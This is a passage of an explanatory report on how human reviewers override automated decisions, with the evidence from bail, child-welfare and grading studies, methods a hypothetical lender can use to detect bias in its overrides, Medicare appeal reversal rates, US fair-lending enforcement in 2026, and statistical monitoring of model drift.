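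When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of cases in which the correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They also overrode some scores that were too high. The software marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down. Even so, they investigated only 66% of the marked cases, and 57% of those marked by mistake.

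Social workers' findings from their visits support these choices. Among investigated cases in the same 11 to 15 band, families later received services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. But nobody visited the families whose cases staff had turned down, so some mistakes may have gone unseen.

Staff could listen to the call and open the county's records, which still held the correct data. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and newer staff might rely on the score more. The study could not measure how much each of these helped. It also defined a correct score as the one the tool would have given without the fault. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch bad data, but much weaker evidence that they can improve on a tool that is working properly.

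### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024; journal version 2025) reports a randomised trial of a bail tool. Seeing the tool's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the tool's score, or with a large language model, would have made decisions less accurate.

This seems to conflict with the earlier bail study, in which the tool beat most judges. Both results could be right if the tools differed in quality, or if the judge in the trial was unusually good. As D’Amour explains, random assignment can measure the difference between judging with and without the tool's recommendations. It can only set limits on the answer to the trial's other question, how well the AI would do alone, because nobody observes what would have happened to people the judge detained but the AI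 would have released.

Experiments with known right answers avoid the problem. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 paper on face matching, reviews earlier studies in which people with AI help never did better than the AI alone. A person's final answer differs from the AI's only when they override it, so the overrides in those studies did not improve results overall. In face matching, the person and the AI look at the same two photographs, so the person has little extra information to contribute.

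People may make better override decisions if they know when the AI is unsure. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports a trial with 30 pharmacists. Wrong advice from an AI that gave no sign of its uncertainty made their checks of medicines less accurate. Showing the AI's uncertainty protected them against wrong advice to approve a medicine.

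The older pattern therefore mostly holds, although the bail trial is an exception. The evidence is thin for a lender whose system uses a current language model, because the bail trial's model is older than those of late 2026 and none of these studies measures the results of overriding a language model's recommendations in everyday work.

### When overrides help

What the person knew explains much of the difference between these results. The hotline staff had correct records that the score had missed. The probation officers often added weight for a drug problem that the tool had already counted. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this mistake as correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI's advice as independent of their own information even when both rest on the same evidence. For example, a loan reviewer who declines a recommended approval because of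 the applicant's debts may be penalising her twice, since the system had already taken those debts into account.

Extra information helps only if it predicts the outcome. The bail judges who became stricter after hearing about another defendant's violence were using information the tool lacked, but it was irrelevant to the defendant whose case they were deciding.

The lender can look for the same pattern in its own reason codes. Suppose the year's 1,152 approvals against the recommendation divide as follows.

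| Reason for approving | Loans | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document the system did not have | 576 | 46 (8.0%) | $300,000 |
| A factor the system had already counted | 384 | 65 (16.9%) | −$6,000 |
| No specific reason | 192 | 33 (17.2%) | −$6,000 |
| All | 1,152 | 144 (12.5%) | $288,000 |

All of the profit comes from the first group. The gap between its default rate and the second group's is about four standard errors, so chance probably doesn't explain it. However, the second group's default rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 13% to 21%, which includes the break-even rate, so the lender can't yet tell whether those overrides lose money. The lender should also check that the files in the first group contain the documents, because reviewers may start choosing whichever reason managers prefer.

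### Appeals as an outside check

Appeals can reveal some mistaken declines that repayment records can't. When an applicant appeals, someone looks at the case again, often with new evidence. The share of appeals that succeed is the reversal rate.

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. These plans often require approval before treatment. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), a report by the health policy research group KFF, found that the six largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025. The rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene. Insurers use AI for some of this work, but the figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones.

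The reversal rate for 2024 was higher, at 80.7%, according to *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, the American Hospital Association's summary of an earlier KFF analysis. The 2025 figure covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests, and gives more weight to insurers with more members, so the lower rate doesn't show that denials became more accurate.

Few people appeal, so neither figure shows that most denials were wrong. In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, and patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. About 380,000 appeals succeeded, which is 9% of all denials. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

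The people who appeal are also not typical. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives government inspectors' figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
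| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals about nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as the others, but the shares of all denials reversed were much closer.

A reversal may also be weak evidence that the original decision was wrong. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. Insurers also have their own reasons to reverse denials. If a Medicare Advantage plan rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might deny freely and reverse whenever someone appeals.

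The lender's reversal rate could mislead it in the same way. Suppose 300 of its 3,000 monthly declines are wrong and every appeal is decided correctly. If 60 of the 300 wrongly declined applicants appeal, along with 54 of the 2,700 rightly declined, the reversal rate is 60/114, or 53%. If a longer appeal form then discourages some of them, so that only 30 wrongly declined and 14 rightly declined applicants appeal, the reversal rate rises to 30/44, or 68%, even though the lender makes as many mistakes as before and corrects only half as many.

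A lender should report the numbers of declines and appeals alongside the reversal rate, and record whether each reversal relied on new evidence. A reversal on the original file points to a mistake by the system or the reviewer, while one based on new evidence, such as a payslip, may not. To learn about the people who never appeal, the lender can send a random sample of their files for blind second review.

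## Detecting bias in recommendations, reviews and overrides

Overrides can improve the lender's decisions on average even if reviewers correct the system's mistakes more readily for some applicants than for others. To detect this difference, the lender has to split its figures by group. Suppose 6,000 of the month's 10,000 applicants belong to group A and 4,000 to group B, which could be two ethnic groups, two age groups, or men and women.

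### Four points where bias can enter

Bias can enter through the recommendation, the choice of which cases a person reviews, the override, and the notice or appeal that follows a refusal. The decision records provide a measure of bias at each of these points.

| Point | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Applicants the system recommends approving | 4,200/6,000 = 70.0% | 2,848/4,000 = 71.2% |
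| Choice of cases to review | Recommended declines that reach a reviewer | 600/1,800 = 33.3% | 400/1,152 = 34.7% |
| Override | Reviewed declines that reviewers approve | 72/600 = 12.0% | 24/400 = 6.0% |
| Override | Reviewed approvals that reviewers decline | 72/1,200 = 6.0% | 72/800 = 9.0% |
| Notice | Notices due that the lender failed to deliver | 10/1,764 = 0.6% | 20/1,176 = 1.7% |
| Appeal | Declined applicants who appeal | 84/1,800 = 4.7% | 30/1,200 = 2.5% |
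| Final decision, before appeals | Applicants approved | 4,200/6,000 = 70.0% | 2,800/4,000 = 70.0% |

A lender that compared only final decisions would see a 70% approval rate in both groups and investigate no further. But the system recommended approving a slightly larger share of group B, and the reviewers' overrides cancelled this out. If they had overridden group B's recommendations at group A's rates, they would have approved 48 of its recommended declines instead of 24, and declined 48 of its recommended approvals instead of 72. Together, these changes would have given another 48 people in group B a loan that month.

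A gap in final decisions would be just as hard to interpret, because the remedy could be a new model, a change in how reviewers work or a change in the routing rules. Reviewers can overturn a recommended decline only if the file reaches them. If the lender sent them 40% of group A's recommended declines and 20% of group B's, those in group A would be twice as likely to get a second look, even if the reviewers treated both groups alike.

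The notice and appeal rows show a separate problem, which is that group B's notices go missing three times as often as group A's and its declined applicants appeal about half as often. If 45 of group A's 84 appeals and 15 of group B's 30 succeed, the reversal rates look fair at 54% and 50%. But they exclude the people in group B who never appealed, perhaps because the lender writes to everyone in a language some of them read poorly.

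### Measuring the gap in overrides

The 12% and 6% approval rates could differ by chance. To test this, an analyst divides the gap by its standard error, using the approval rate for both groups together (96/1,000, or 9.6%):

*z* = (0.12 − 0.06) ÷ √(0.096 × 0.904 × (1/600 + 1/400)) = 3.2

If reviewers' underlying approval rate were the same for both groups, a gap this large in either direction would occur in about one month out of 600. The gap in the other kind of override, 6% against 9%, is 2.5 standard errors.

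The test measures how surprising the gap is, not how big it is. The usual measure of size is the selection-rate ratio, which here is 6%/12%, or 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies popularised in their 1978 hiring guidelines, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure puts a group at a disadvantage.

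The four-fifths rule is easy to apply, but an analyst who wants to reassure the board can manipulate it by choosing which outcome to count. The lender's reviewers approve group B's recommended declines at half the rate of group A's, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8. But they leave 94% of group A's recommended approvals in place and 91% of group B's, a ratio of 0.97, which passes easily. If the lender instead counts the approvals that reviewers reverse, the rates are 6% for group A and 9% for group B, or 1.5 times as high.

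The rule also doesn't depend on the number of cases. With 50 applicants in each group, six approvals in one and three in the other would give the same ratio of 0.5, but the gap between the approval rates would be only one standard error. With the lender's real numbers, the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.32 to 0.78. The lender should report the two rates, the ratio and its range together.

### Explanations other than bias

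A real gap may have a cause other than bias. For example, more applicants in group A may have sent an extra document, such as a new employment contract, that gave reviewers a good reason to approve. The lender can check this by comparing applicants who supplied the same documents. The table shows two possible results, both with overall rates of 12% and 6%.

| Extra document supplied? | Documents explain the gap: A | Documents explain the gap: B | Documents do not explain it: A | Documents do not explain it: B |
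|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60/300 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% | 60/300 = 20% | 20/200 = 10% |
| No | 12/300 = 4% | 14/350 = 4% | 12/300 = 4% | 4/200 = 2% |
| All | 72/600 = 12% | 24/400 = 6% | 72/600 = 12% | 24/400 = 6% |

When several factors matter at once, the subgroups become too small to compare directly, and analysts use logistic regression instead. It estimates how the odds of approval vary with group when the other recorded factors stay the same:

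log(odds of approval) = *a* + *b* × (group B) + *c* × (document supplied) + *d* × (debt) + …

If documents account for the whole gap, *b* is zero. In the second version of the table, *b* is about −0.8, so an applicant in group B has less than half the approval odds of a group A applicant with the same documents.

Adding a factor to the comparison can hide bias if staff influenced that factor. Suppose employees phone applicants in group A to ask for a missing contract but don't phone those in group B. If the regression includes document completeness, the gap between the groups will appear to come from missing documents, although unequal help caused it. An analyst should include only factors that staff could not have influenced, or check separately that staff treated the groups alike.

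Differences between branches raise a similar difficulty. Suppose reviewers at one branch approve 14% of recommended declines and those at another approve 4%, regardless of the applicant's group. If four fifths of group A and one fifth of group B apply through the first branch, the overall rates of these approvals are 12% for group A and 6% for group B. A regression that includes the branch shows no gap between the groups. But an applicant's branch is weak evidence of whether she can repay, so group B is still disadvantaged by a difference that the merits of the cases do not explain. Assigning files to reviewers at random across branches would remove that difference.

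### How bank examiners compare overrides

Bank examiners look for the same patterns by reading files. The OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023), a handbook for the agency's examiners, advises them to check first whether overrides occur at similar rates in the protected group and a comparison group, and among applicants with similar characteristics. If the pattern raises concerns, the agency chooses between a statistical model and a manual comparison. According to the handbook, a manual comparison is probably sufficient where underwriters follow simple guidelines, document their decisions well and don't handle a particularly large volume.

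At the invented lender, an examiner comparing files by hand would start with the 72 people in group A whom reviewers approved against the recommendation. The examiner would note the reason for each approval and the worst credit score among the 72, then look for people in group B whom reviewers left declined even though the same reason applied and their scores were at least that good. If reviewers approved ten people in group A because a relative had guaranteed the loan, but declined three in group B who also had guarantors and better scores, the lender would have to explain those three files.

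To check recommended approvals that reviewers declined, the examiner takes the reasons reviewers gave for declining people in group B and looks for people in group A with the same problem and equal or worse scores who got their loans. This comparison is easier to act on than a regression coefficient because it identifies specific cases. However, it can miss a small bias spread over many files if each has a plausible reason for the decline.

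To detect unequal help, the handbook also suggests comparing 50 denied applicants from the protected group who scored just below the cutoff with 50 approved applicants from the comparison group who scored just above it. Examiners check whether staff described both groups' qualifications consistently and offered them the same assistance. Borderline applicants are the right ones to study because staff have the most room for favouritism when someone is neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified.

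The OCC lists warning signs that an override policy leaves room for discrimination, including subjective reviews that can reverse a score, several criteria with no guidance on which matters most, and frequent use of "other" as the reason for an override. The handbook extends the comparison to prices, where a high-side override means the borrower paid more than the bank's policy indicated. A lender that approves groups at the same rate could still be charging one group more.

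### Comparing error rates

Even a careful comparison of override rates can mislead, because the system may have made more mistakes about one group. Suppose the lender orders a blind second review of all 1,000 reviewed declines. Either of these results is compatible with the 72 and 24 approvals:

| | Group A, either case | Group B, reviewers biased | Group B, reviewers even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
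| Recommended declines | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrongly recommended | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers corrected | 60 (67%) | 18 (30%) | 20 (67%) |
| Right recommendations that reviewers reversed | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Total approved | 72 | 24 | 24 |

If the reviewers are biased, they correct two thirds of the mistakes that harm group A and fewer than a third of those that harm group B. If they are even-handed, they correct the same share for both groups, and the override rates differ because the system was wrong in 15% of group A's reviewed declines but only 7.5% of group B's, and the reviewers corrected some of those mistakes. In that case, forcing the override rates to match would make the decisions less fair.

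Basir turns this kind of comparison into a monitored limit, using a loan system as an example. The false-negative rates of any two groups may differ by no more than *ε*, an amount the organisation sets in advance. A false negative here can be a qualified applicant whom the system declines. The lender could apply the same limit to its reviewers by comparing the share of wrong declines they leave uncorrected for each group, which is 33% for one and 70% for the other in the biased case. Basir gives no data on what value of *ε* is reasonable.

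The comparison requires knowing the right answer. A blind second review can't reveal an unfair lending policy because the second reviewer applies the same policy. Repayment records have the selective labels problem, since they only cover applicants who received loans.

Error rates can also differ between groups when a score is equally accurate for both. *Beyond The Algorithm* (Center for Court Innovation, 2019) described this in pretrial risk assessment, where overall accuracy was similar across groups but more Black defendants were wrongly labelled high-risk. If the characteristics that raise the score are more common in one group, more of its harmless members will score above any cutoff. When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another, a score generally can't have equal error rates and also mean the same risk for everyone.

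### Why default rates can mislead

Economists' outcome test looks for bias by comparing default rates among approved borrowers from different groups. It assumes that if reviewers hold group B to a higher standard, the group B members who get loans will be safer and default less.

The test can indicate bias where there is none. Suppose reviewers approve anyone with less than a 15% chance of default. Among group A's approved borrowers, half have a 4% risk and half a 14% risk, so 9% default. Among group B's, 80% have a 4% risk and 20% a 14% risk, so 6% default. Group B's lower default rate makes it look as if reviewers held that group to a stricter standard, but they used the same cutoff for both.

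It can also miss real bias. Suppose reviewers decline everyone in group B with a risk above 10%, and everyone they approve, in either group, has a risk of 9%. Both groups then default at 9%, and the test shows no bias.

Both errors arise because the test uses the average risk of approved borrowers, whereas a standard sets the highest risk reviewers will accept. This problem is called infra-marginality. Most approved borrowers are well inside the cutoff, so their average risk depends on how risk is spread within the group. The lender needs to compare the borrowers whom reviewers only just approved. In the first example, these borrowers have a 14% risk in both groups, which correctly indicates equal treatment. In the second, they have a 14% risk in group A and a 9% risk in group B.

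Finding the borderline cases is difficult because nobody records how close a reviewer came to saying no. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull got round this problem by using the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct in each racial group, including the people whom judges had detained. They then adjusted the comparison of release rates for differences in risk. They found that about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from the judges' decisions rather than from differences in risk. The invented lender could use the same method if it assigned files at random, but with 12 reviewers its estimates would be rough.

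### Whether overrides widen or narrow gaps

Kentucky judges applied the same bail recommendations unequally to Black and white defendants. Judges could already see whether a tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending no money bail for the low and moderate groups. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) uses them as a comparison group. The recommendations made lenient bail about 50% more common, but they helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same risk score.

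In an earlier draft, the increase was 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The draft also separated the effect of the recommendations from the effect of judges' overrides. If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

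As with the lender's two branches, most of the difference arose between judges, not within any one judge's decisions. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. Albright suggests that these judges expected less political protection from following the recommendations in racially mixed places, though the data can't confirm the motive. The finding on race also needs some caution because a later version of the paper, Albright (2025), has no section on race. That version puts the effect of the recommendations themselves at 30% to 40% for borderline cases. It also reports that a judge on the phone to a court officer only had to give a reason, such as "flight risk", to override a recommendation.

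*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), a study of sentencing in Virginia, also found racial disparities both in the risk score and in how judges used it. Judges were more likely to follow its lenient recommendations for white defendants.

At Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, by contrast, overrides narrowed the racial gap. Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's choices with what would have happened if the county had followed the risk score alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis on 35,697 children after the county supplied better data.

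| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The tool alone would have produced a much larger gap than the staff did. But the county never let the tool decide alone, so this result is hypothetical and depends on which scores would have triggered an investigation. The first two rows are also nearly the same. The staff kept the tool from widening the racial gap, but there is little sign that staff and tool together narrowed the earlier gap.

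A smaller gap also does not prove that decisions are better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff, but with the corrected data it was two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. They measured accuracy partly by later events such as foster placement, which an investigation can itself cause. The result on the gap is more trustworthy because it barely changed when the data were corrected.

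Risk scores can also reduce bias in human decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving staff access to a risk score reduced the excess of investigations among low-risk Black children. Workers may have used the score as a benchmark instead of relying on a stereotype. So a lender can't assume that its system will be fairer than its reviewers, or the reverse.

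How people supervise AI may depend on the direction of its mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a mark of 5 out of 10 for a piece of student work. The mark was too harsh in a randomly chosen half of the cases, where the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other half, where it deserved 2. The researchers also randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grader.

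When teachers were told that a harsh mark came from a colleague, their own marks were about 1.4 points from the correct one. When they were told it came from the AI, their marks were 0.3 points further away, an increase of 22%. The stated source made no detectable difference for lenient marks. Teachers who rated the grader as more competent were more likely to leave a harsh mark unchanged, but they gave those ratings after seeing the mark, so the evidence that perceived competence explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself.

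The "fairness gap" in Goulas and colleagues' experiment is the distance from the correct mark, not a difference between groups of students, so the experiment bears on group bias only indirectly. If the lender's system makes more harsh mistakes about group B, and reviewers hesitate to correct a harsh machine, more mistakes about group B will go uncorrected. The teachers' task was also unusually easy because they had a checklist of the right answers. Loan files come with no checklist, and the effect there could be larger or smaller.

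### When the lender does not know who belongs to which group

All these comparisons require knowing each applicant's group, and the lender often doesn't have that information. Asking applicants is the most accurate method, but some will decline to answer, and they may differ from those who do. The lender should report them as a separate "not stated" group. If their override rate is far from everyone else's, the gap between groups among applicants who answered may not hold for those who didn't.

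US credit law generally bars lenders from asking about race, religion, national origin or sex, although mortgage lenders have to collect some of this information. An exception covers self-tests, in which a lender gathers new data specifically to check its own compliance. According to the OCC handbook, examiners look for a written plan that states the test's purpose, method, area, loan types and dates. The lender must tell applicants that answering is optional, that it wants the information to monitor its compliance, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer.

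The results of a self-test are privileged, so examiners should not request them unless the lender has disclosed them or otherwise lost the privilege. An analysis of data already in the loan files is only a "self-evaluation", which examiners may ask to see. A lender would still be wiser to get legal advice and then do the analysis than to avoid it for fear of disclosure, since examiners can compare the same files themselves.

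Where nobody has asked, analysts can estimate a person's ethnic group from their surname and address. A common method starts with the share of people with that surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where each group lives. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and an applicant lives in a district that is home to 2% of all group B and 0.5% of all group A. Her probability of belonging to group B is

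(0.30 × 0.02) ÷ (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.70 × 0.005) = 63%

Rounding this up and recording her as a member of group B would be a mistake. Across many applicants, such errors can hide part of the difference between groups. If a fifth of the people assigned to each group really belong to the other, and the errors are unrelated to how reviewers treat people, true override rates of 12% and 6% will appear as 10.8% and 7.2%, which shrinks the gap from 6 percentage points to 3.6. A lender that finds no gap using estimated groups may therefore still have one.

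Errors can also exaggerate a gap. The method is most accurate for people with distinctive surnames in segregated districts. If those districts are also poorer, some of the apparent ethnic gap is a difference in wealth. Analysts can reduce the effect of misclassification by weighting each applicant by probability (for example, 63% in group B and 37% in group A), but this doesn't remove errors linked to income. The lender can test the method on mortgage applicants, for whom it has both the estimate and the applicant's own answer. The estimates are suitable only for totals and should never appear in an individual's file.

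### US enforcement in late 2026

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. According to the OCC handbook, it does not require prejudice or conscious intent to discriminate. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule, such as a minimum income, harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the law against disparate impact in lending.

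The OCC struck references to disparate impact from the handbook in July 2025. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, amended Regulation B. Under the amended regulation, the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The effects test is another name for disparate impact. The change took effect on 21 July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already told Congress it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had ended its own enforcement of disparate-impact claims by early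 August.

Fair-housing groups and two companies that help lenders test their models for bias sued in Washington over the rule on 27 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organisations representing them. Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

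Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises creditors not to abandon disparate impact analysis, because they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature has passed a bill that would let the state step up its enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing.

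The retreat affects overrides less than it might seem. A gap in the system's recommendations often comes from a neutral input, which raises a question of disparate impact. When a reviewer approves one applicant with a guarantor and declines a similar applicant from a different group, the question is disparate treatment, which remains illegal under the federal Act. The OCC's procedures for comparing overrides address this. A bureau that wants direct evidence of intent may care little about rates of 12% and 6%, but the three unexplained guarantor files would still be a problem for the lender.

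## Detecting drift and process breakdown from patterns in the records

The lender can compare groups using a single month's records, but it has to compare months to detect drift or process breakdown. It then has to work out what caused any change, because a new kind of applicant, a software fault and a tired reviewer can all change the same number.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift in the cases means the applications change. For example, the lender might start taking applications through car dealers and see its share of self-employed applicants double.

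Drift in the system's outputs is a change in its recommendations or confidence scores. It can result from drift in the cases, but it can also happen when a supplier updates the model and the same application gets a different answer.

The third kind, concept drift, is a change in the link between outputs and the truth. Applications and recommendations look the same as before, but more of the recommendations are wrong. If a large local employer is about to close, its staff become less likely to repay, even though their recorded incomes and debts haven't changed.

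The lender can see the first two kinds on the day they happen. To tell them apart, it can run the same 500 old applications through the system every week. If the recommendations change, the system must have changed.

The third kind can't be detected until someone finds out the right answers. Suppose a lender lowers its cap on repayments from 40% to 35% of income, but nobody updates the system. A blind second review can find the resulting policy breaches within days. If a change affects who repays, the lender may have to wait a year or two to find out.

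### The population stability index

Banks usually measure the first two kinds with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts cases into bands and compares each band's current share with its share in a baseline period:

PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

Suppose the lender's confidence scores shift as follows.

| Confidence band | Baseline share | Current share | Difference | Logarithm of ratio | Product |
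|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 0.80) | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| Middle (0.80 to 0.94) | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High (0.95 and above) | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no product is negative and opposite movements can't cancel out, as they can in an average. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that one changed characteristic may raise applicants' predicted risk while another lowers it, leaving the average unchanged.

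An index of 0.063 is below the usual warning threshold of 0.1, but 1,000 of the month's 10,000 applications have moved out of the high band, and the low band has grown by the same number. If the lender sent all the extra low-confidence cases for review, its reviewers would have a third more work.

#### Where 0.1 and 0.25 come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary thresholds for the population stability index to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. In Lewis's example, an index below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not tie these thresholds to a sample size or to a defined amount of change. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) found that the industry used them without reference to how often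 they raise false alarms or miss real shifts.

Both depend on the number of cases. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With three bands, this product exceeds 13.8 by chance about once in 1,000 times. The lender's product is 10,000 × 0.063, or about 630, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the index for a branch with only 50 applications would exceed 0.1 by chance about 8% of the time.

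Potgieter and colleagues simulated the same problem with ten bands. With 50 cases and no real change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of runs. With 500 cases and a true index of 0.1, it almost never reached 0.25. The second result is less of a problem than it sounds, because Lewis's thresholds call for an investigation at 0.1, not a rebuild.

Replacing the fixed lines with an ordinary significance test would create the opposite problem. At 10,000 cases, an index of 0.0014 would be statistically significant, and the lender would investigate changes too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues suggest first choosing the largest tolerable shift in any band, and then testing whether the real shift exceeds it. If the lender tolerates five percentage points, its ten-point shift would clearly trigger an alarm, because chance typically moves a band of this size by less than half a point.

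### Tests of drift detection without true outcomes

A low PSI doesn't mean that the system still works. Solozobov (2026) showed this in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, using 1.37 million loans that the American company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and tracked it with four monitors: PSI for the inputs, PSI for the scores, and two measures of the model's certainty.

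Adding noise to borrowers' incomes and debts raised the input index by up to 1.84. Solozobov then left the applications alone and reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in the first year of monitoring, rising to 25% by the fifth. All four monitors gave the same readings as before. This was guaranteed because the monitors never use outcomes, so they cannot detect a change that affects only outcomes. Criminals can exploit this limit. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraud that changes its pattern while keeping the inputs looking ordinary.

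For the undisturbed loans, the input index was above 0.5 in every year after 2008, and the combined alarm stayed at "critical" from 2011 to 2018, so reviewers couldn't use it to decide when to look. The score index peaked in 2013, when 16% of loans defaulted, and was lower in 2017, when 27% did. However, Solozobov never updated the baseline, so this test was harsher than the one a bank that refreshes its model would face.

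Drift detectors can also flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), a detector of input drift flagged 43% of periods in which unfamiliar radio conditions did no harm, but only 13% of periods in which the model's errors had become severe. A monitor that estimated the errors directly detected 96% of harmful periods, with 8% false alarms, after averaging over five periods. Although the study concerned radio signals, the lender faces the same choice between measuring how unusual its cases are and measuring how often it gets them wrong.

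*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a similar failure. Precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while the monitors without outcome data gave no reliable signal. A detector that received outcomes immediately reacted soon after the decline began. When outcomes took months or years to arrive, as they do in mental health care, the detector did not react before the simulation ended.

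Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's confidence scores. *FMMO* (2026) notes that this method infers a decline only indirectly, without true answers. The estimate depends on the scores being well calibrated, so it would have missed the invented lender's errors on self-employed applicants, for whom the scores stayed high.

#### Adding a few true answers

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true answers with a large number that a model has filled in. In its case studies, this detected harmful changes sooner and more accurately than existing methods. The basic calculation behind such estimates is simple:

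error rate = checker's rate on all cases + (reviewers' rate − checker's rate, on the sampled cases)

Suppose the lender uses a second AI model to check all 5,000 of its confident, unreviewed decisions, and the model marks 300 of them (6%) as wrong. In the earlier blind review of 300 of these decisions, people found 24 errors (8%), while the second model marks 18 of the same decisions (6%) as wrong. Adding this difference of 2 percentage points to the model's 6% for all 5,000 decisions gives an estimated error rate of 8%.

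The human sample alone also gave an estimate of 8%, but adding the checker narrows the uncertainty. If the checker disagreed with the reviewers on only eight of the 300 files, the 95% range is about 6% to 10%, compared with 5% to 11% without it. The lender would need people to review about 840 files to get a range that narrow without the checker. If the checker is poor, the range widens, but the correction still keeps the estimate from being systematically too high or low.

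Most of the evidence for these methods comes from outside daily use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of those 78, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and 9 evaluated monitoring in a live system.

### When a steady override rate hides a change

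Overrides arrive much sooner than repayment records, but a monthly total can hide patterns in them. Suppose the lender splits its 3,000 reviewed recommendations at a confidence score of 0.90.

| | 0.90 and above | Below 0.90 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 20/1,000 = 2% | 220/2,000 = 11% | 240/3,000 = 8% |
| Second month | 60/1,000 = 6% | 180/2,000 = 9% | 240/3,000 = 8% |

Overrides of confident recommendations have tripled, a rise of more than four standard errors, but a control chart or CUSUM chart of the overall override rate would not show it.

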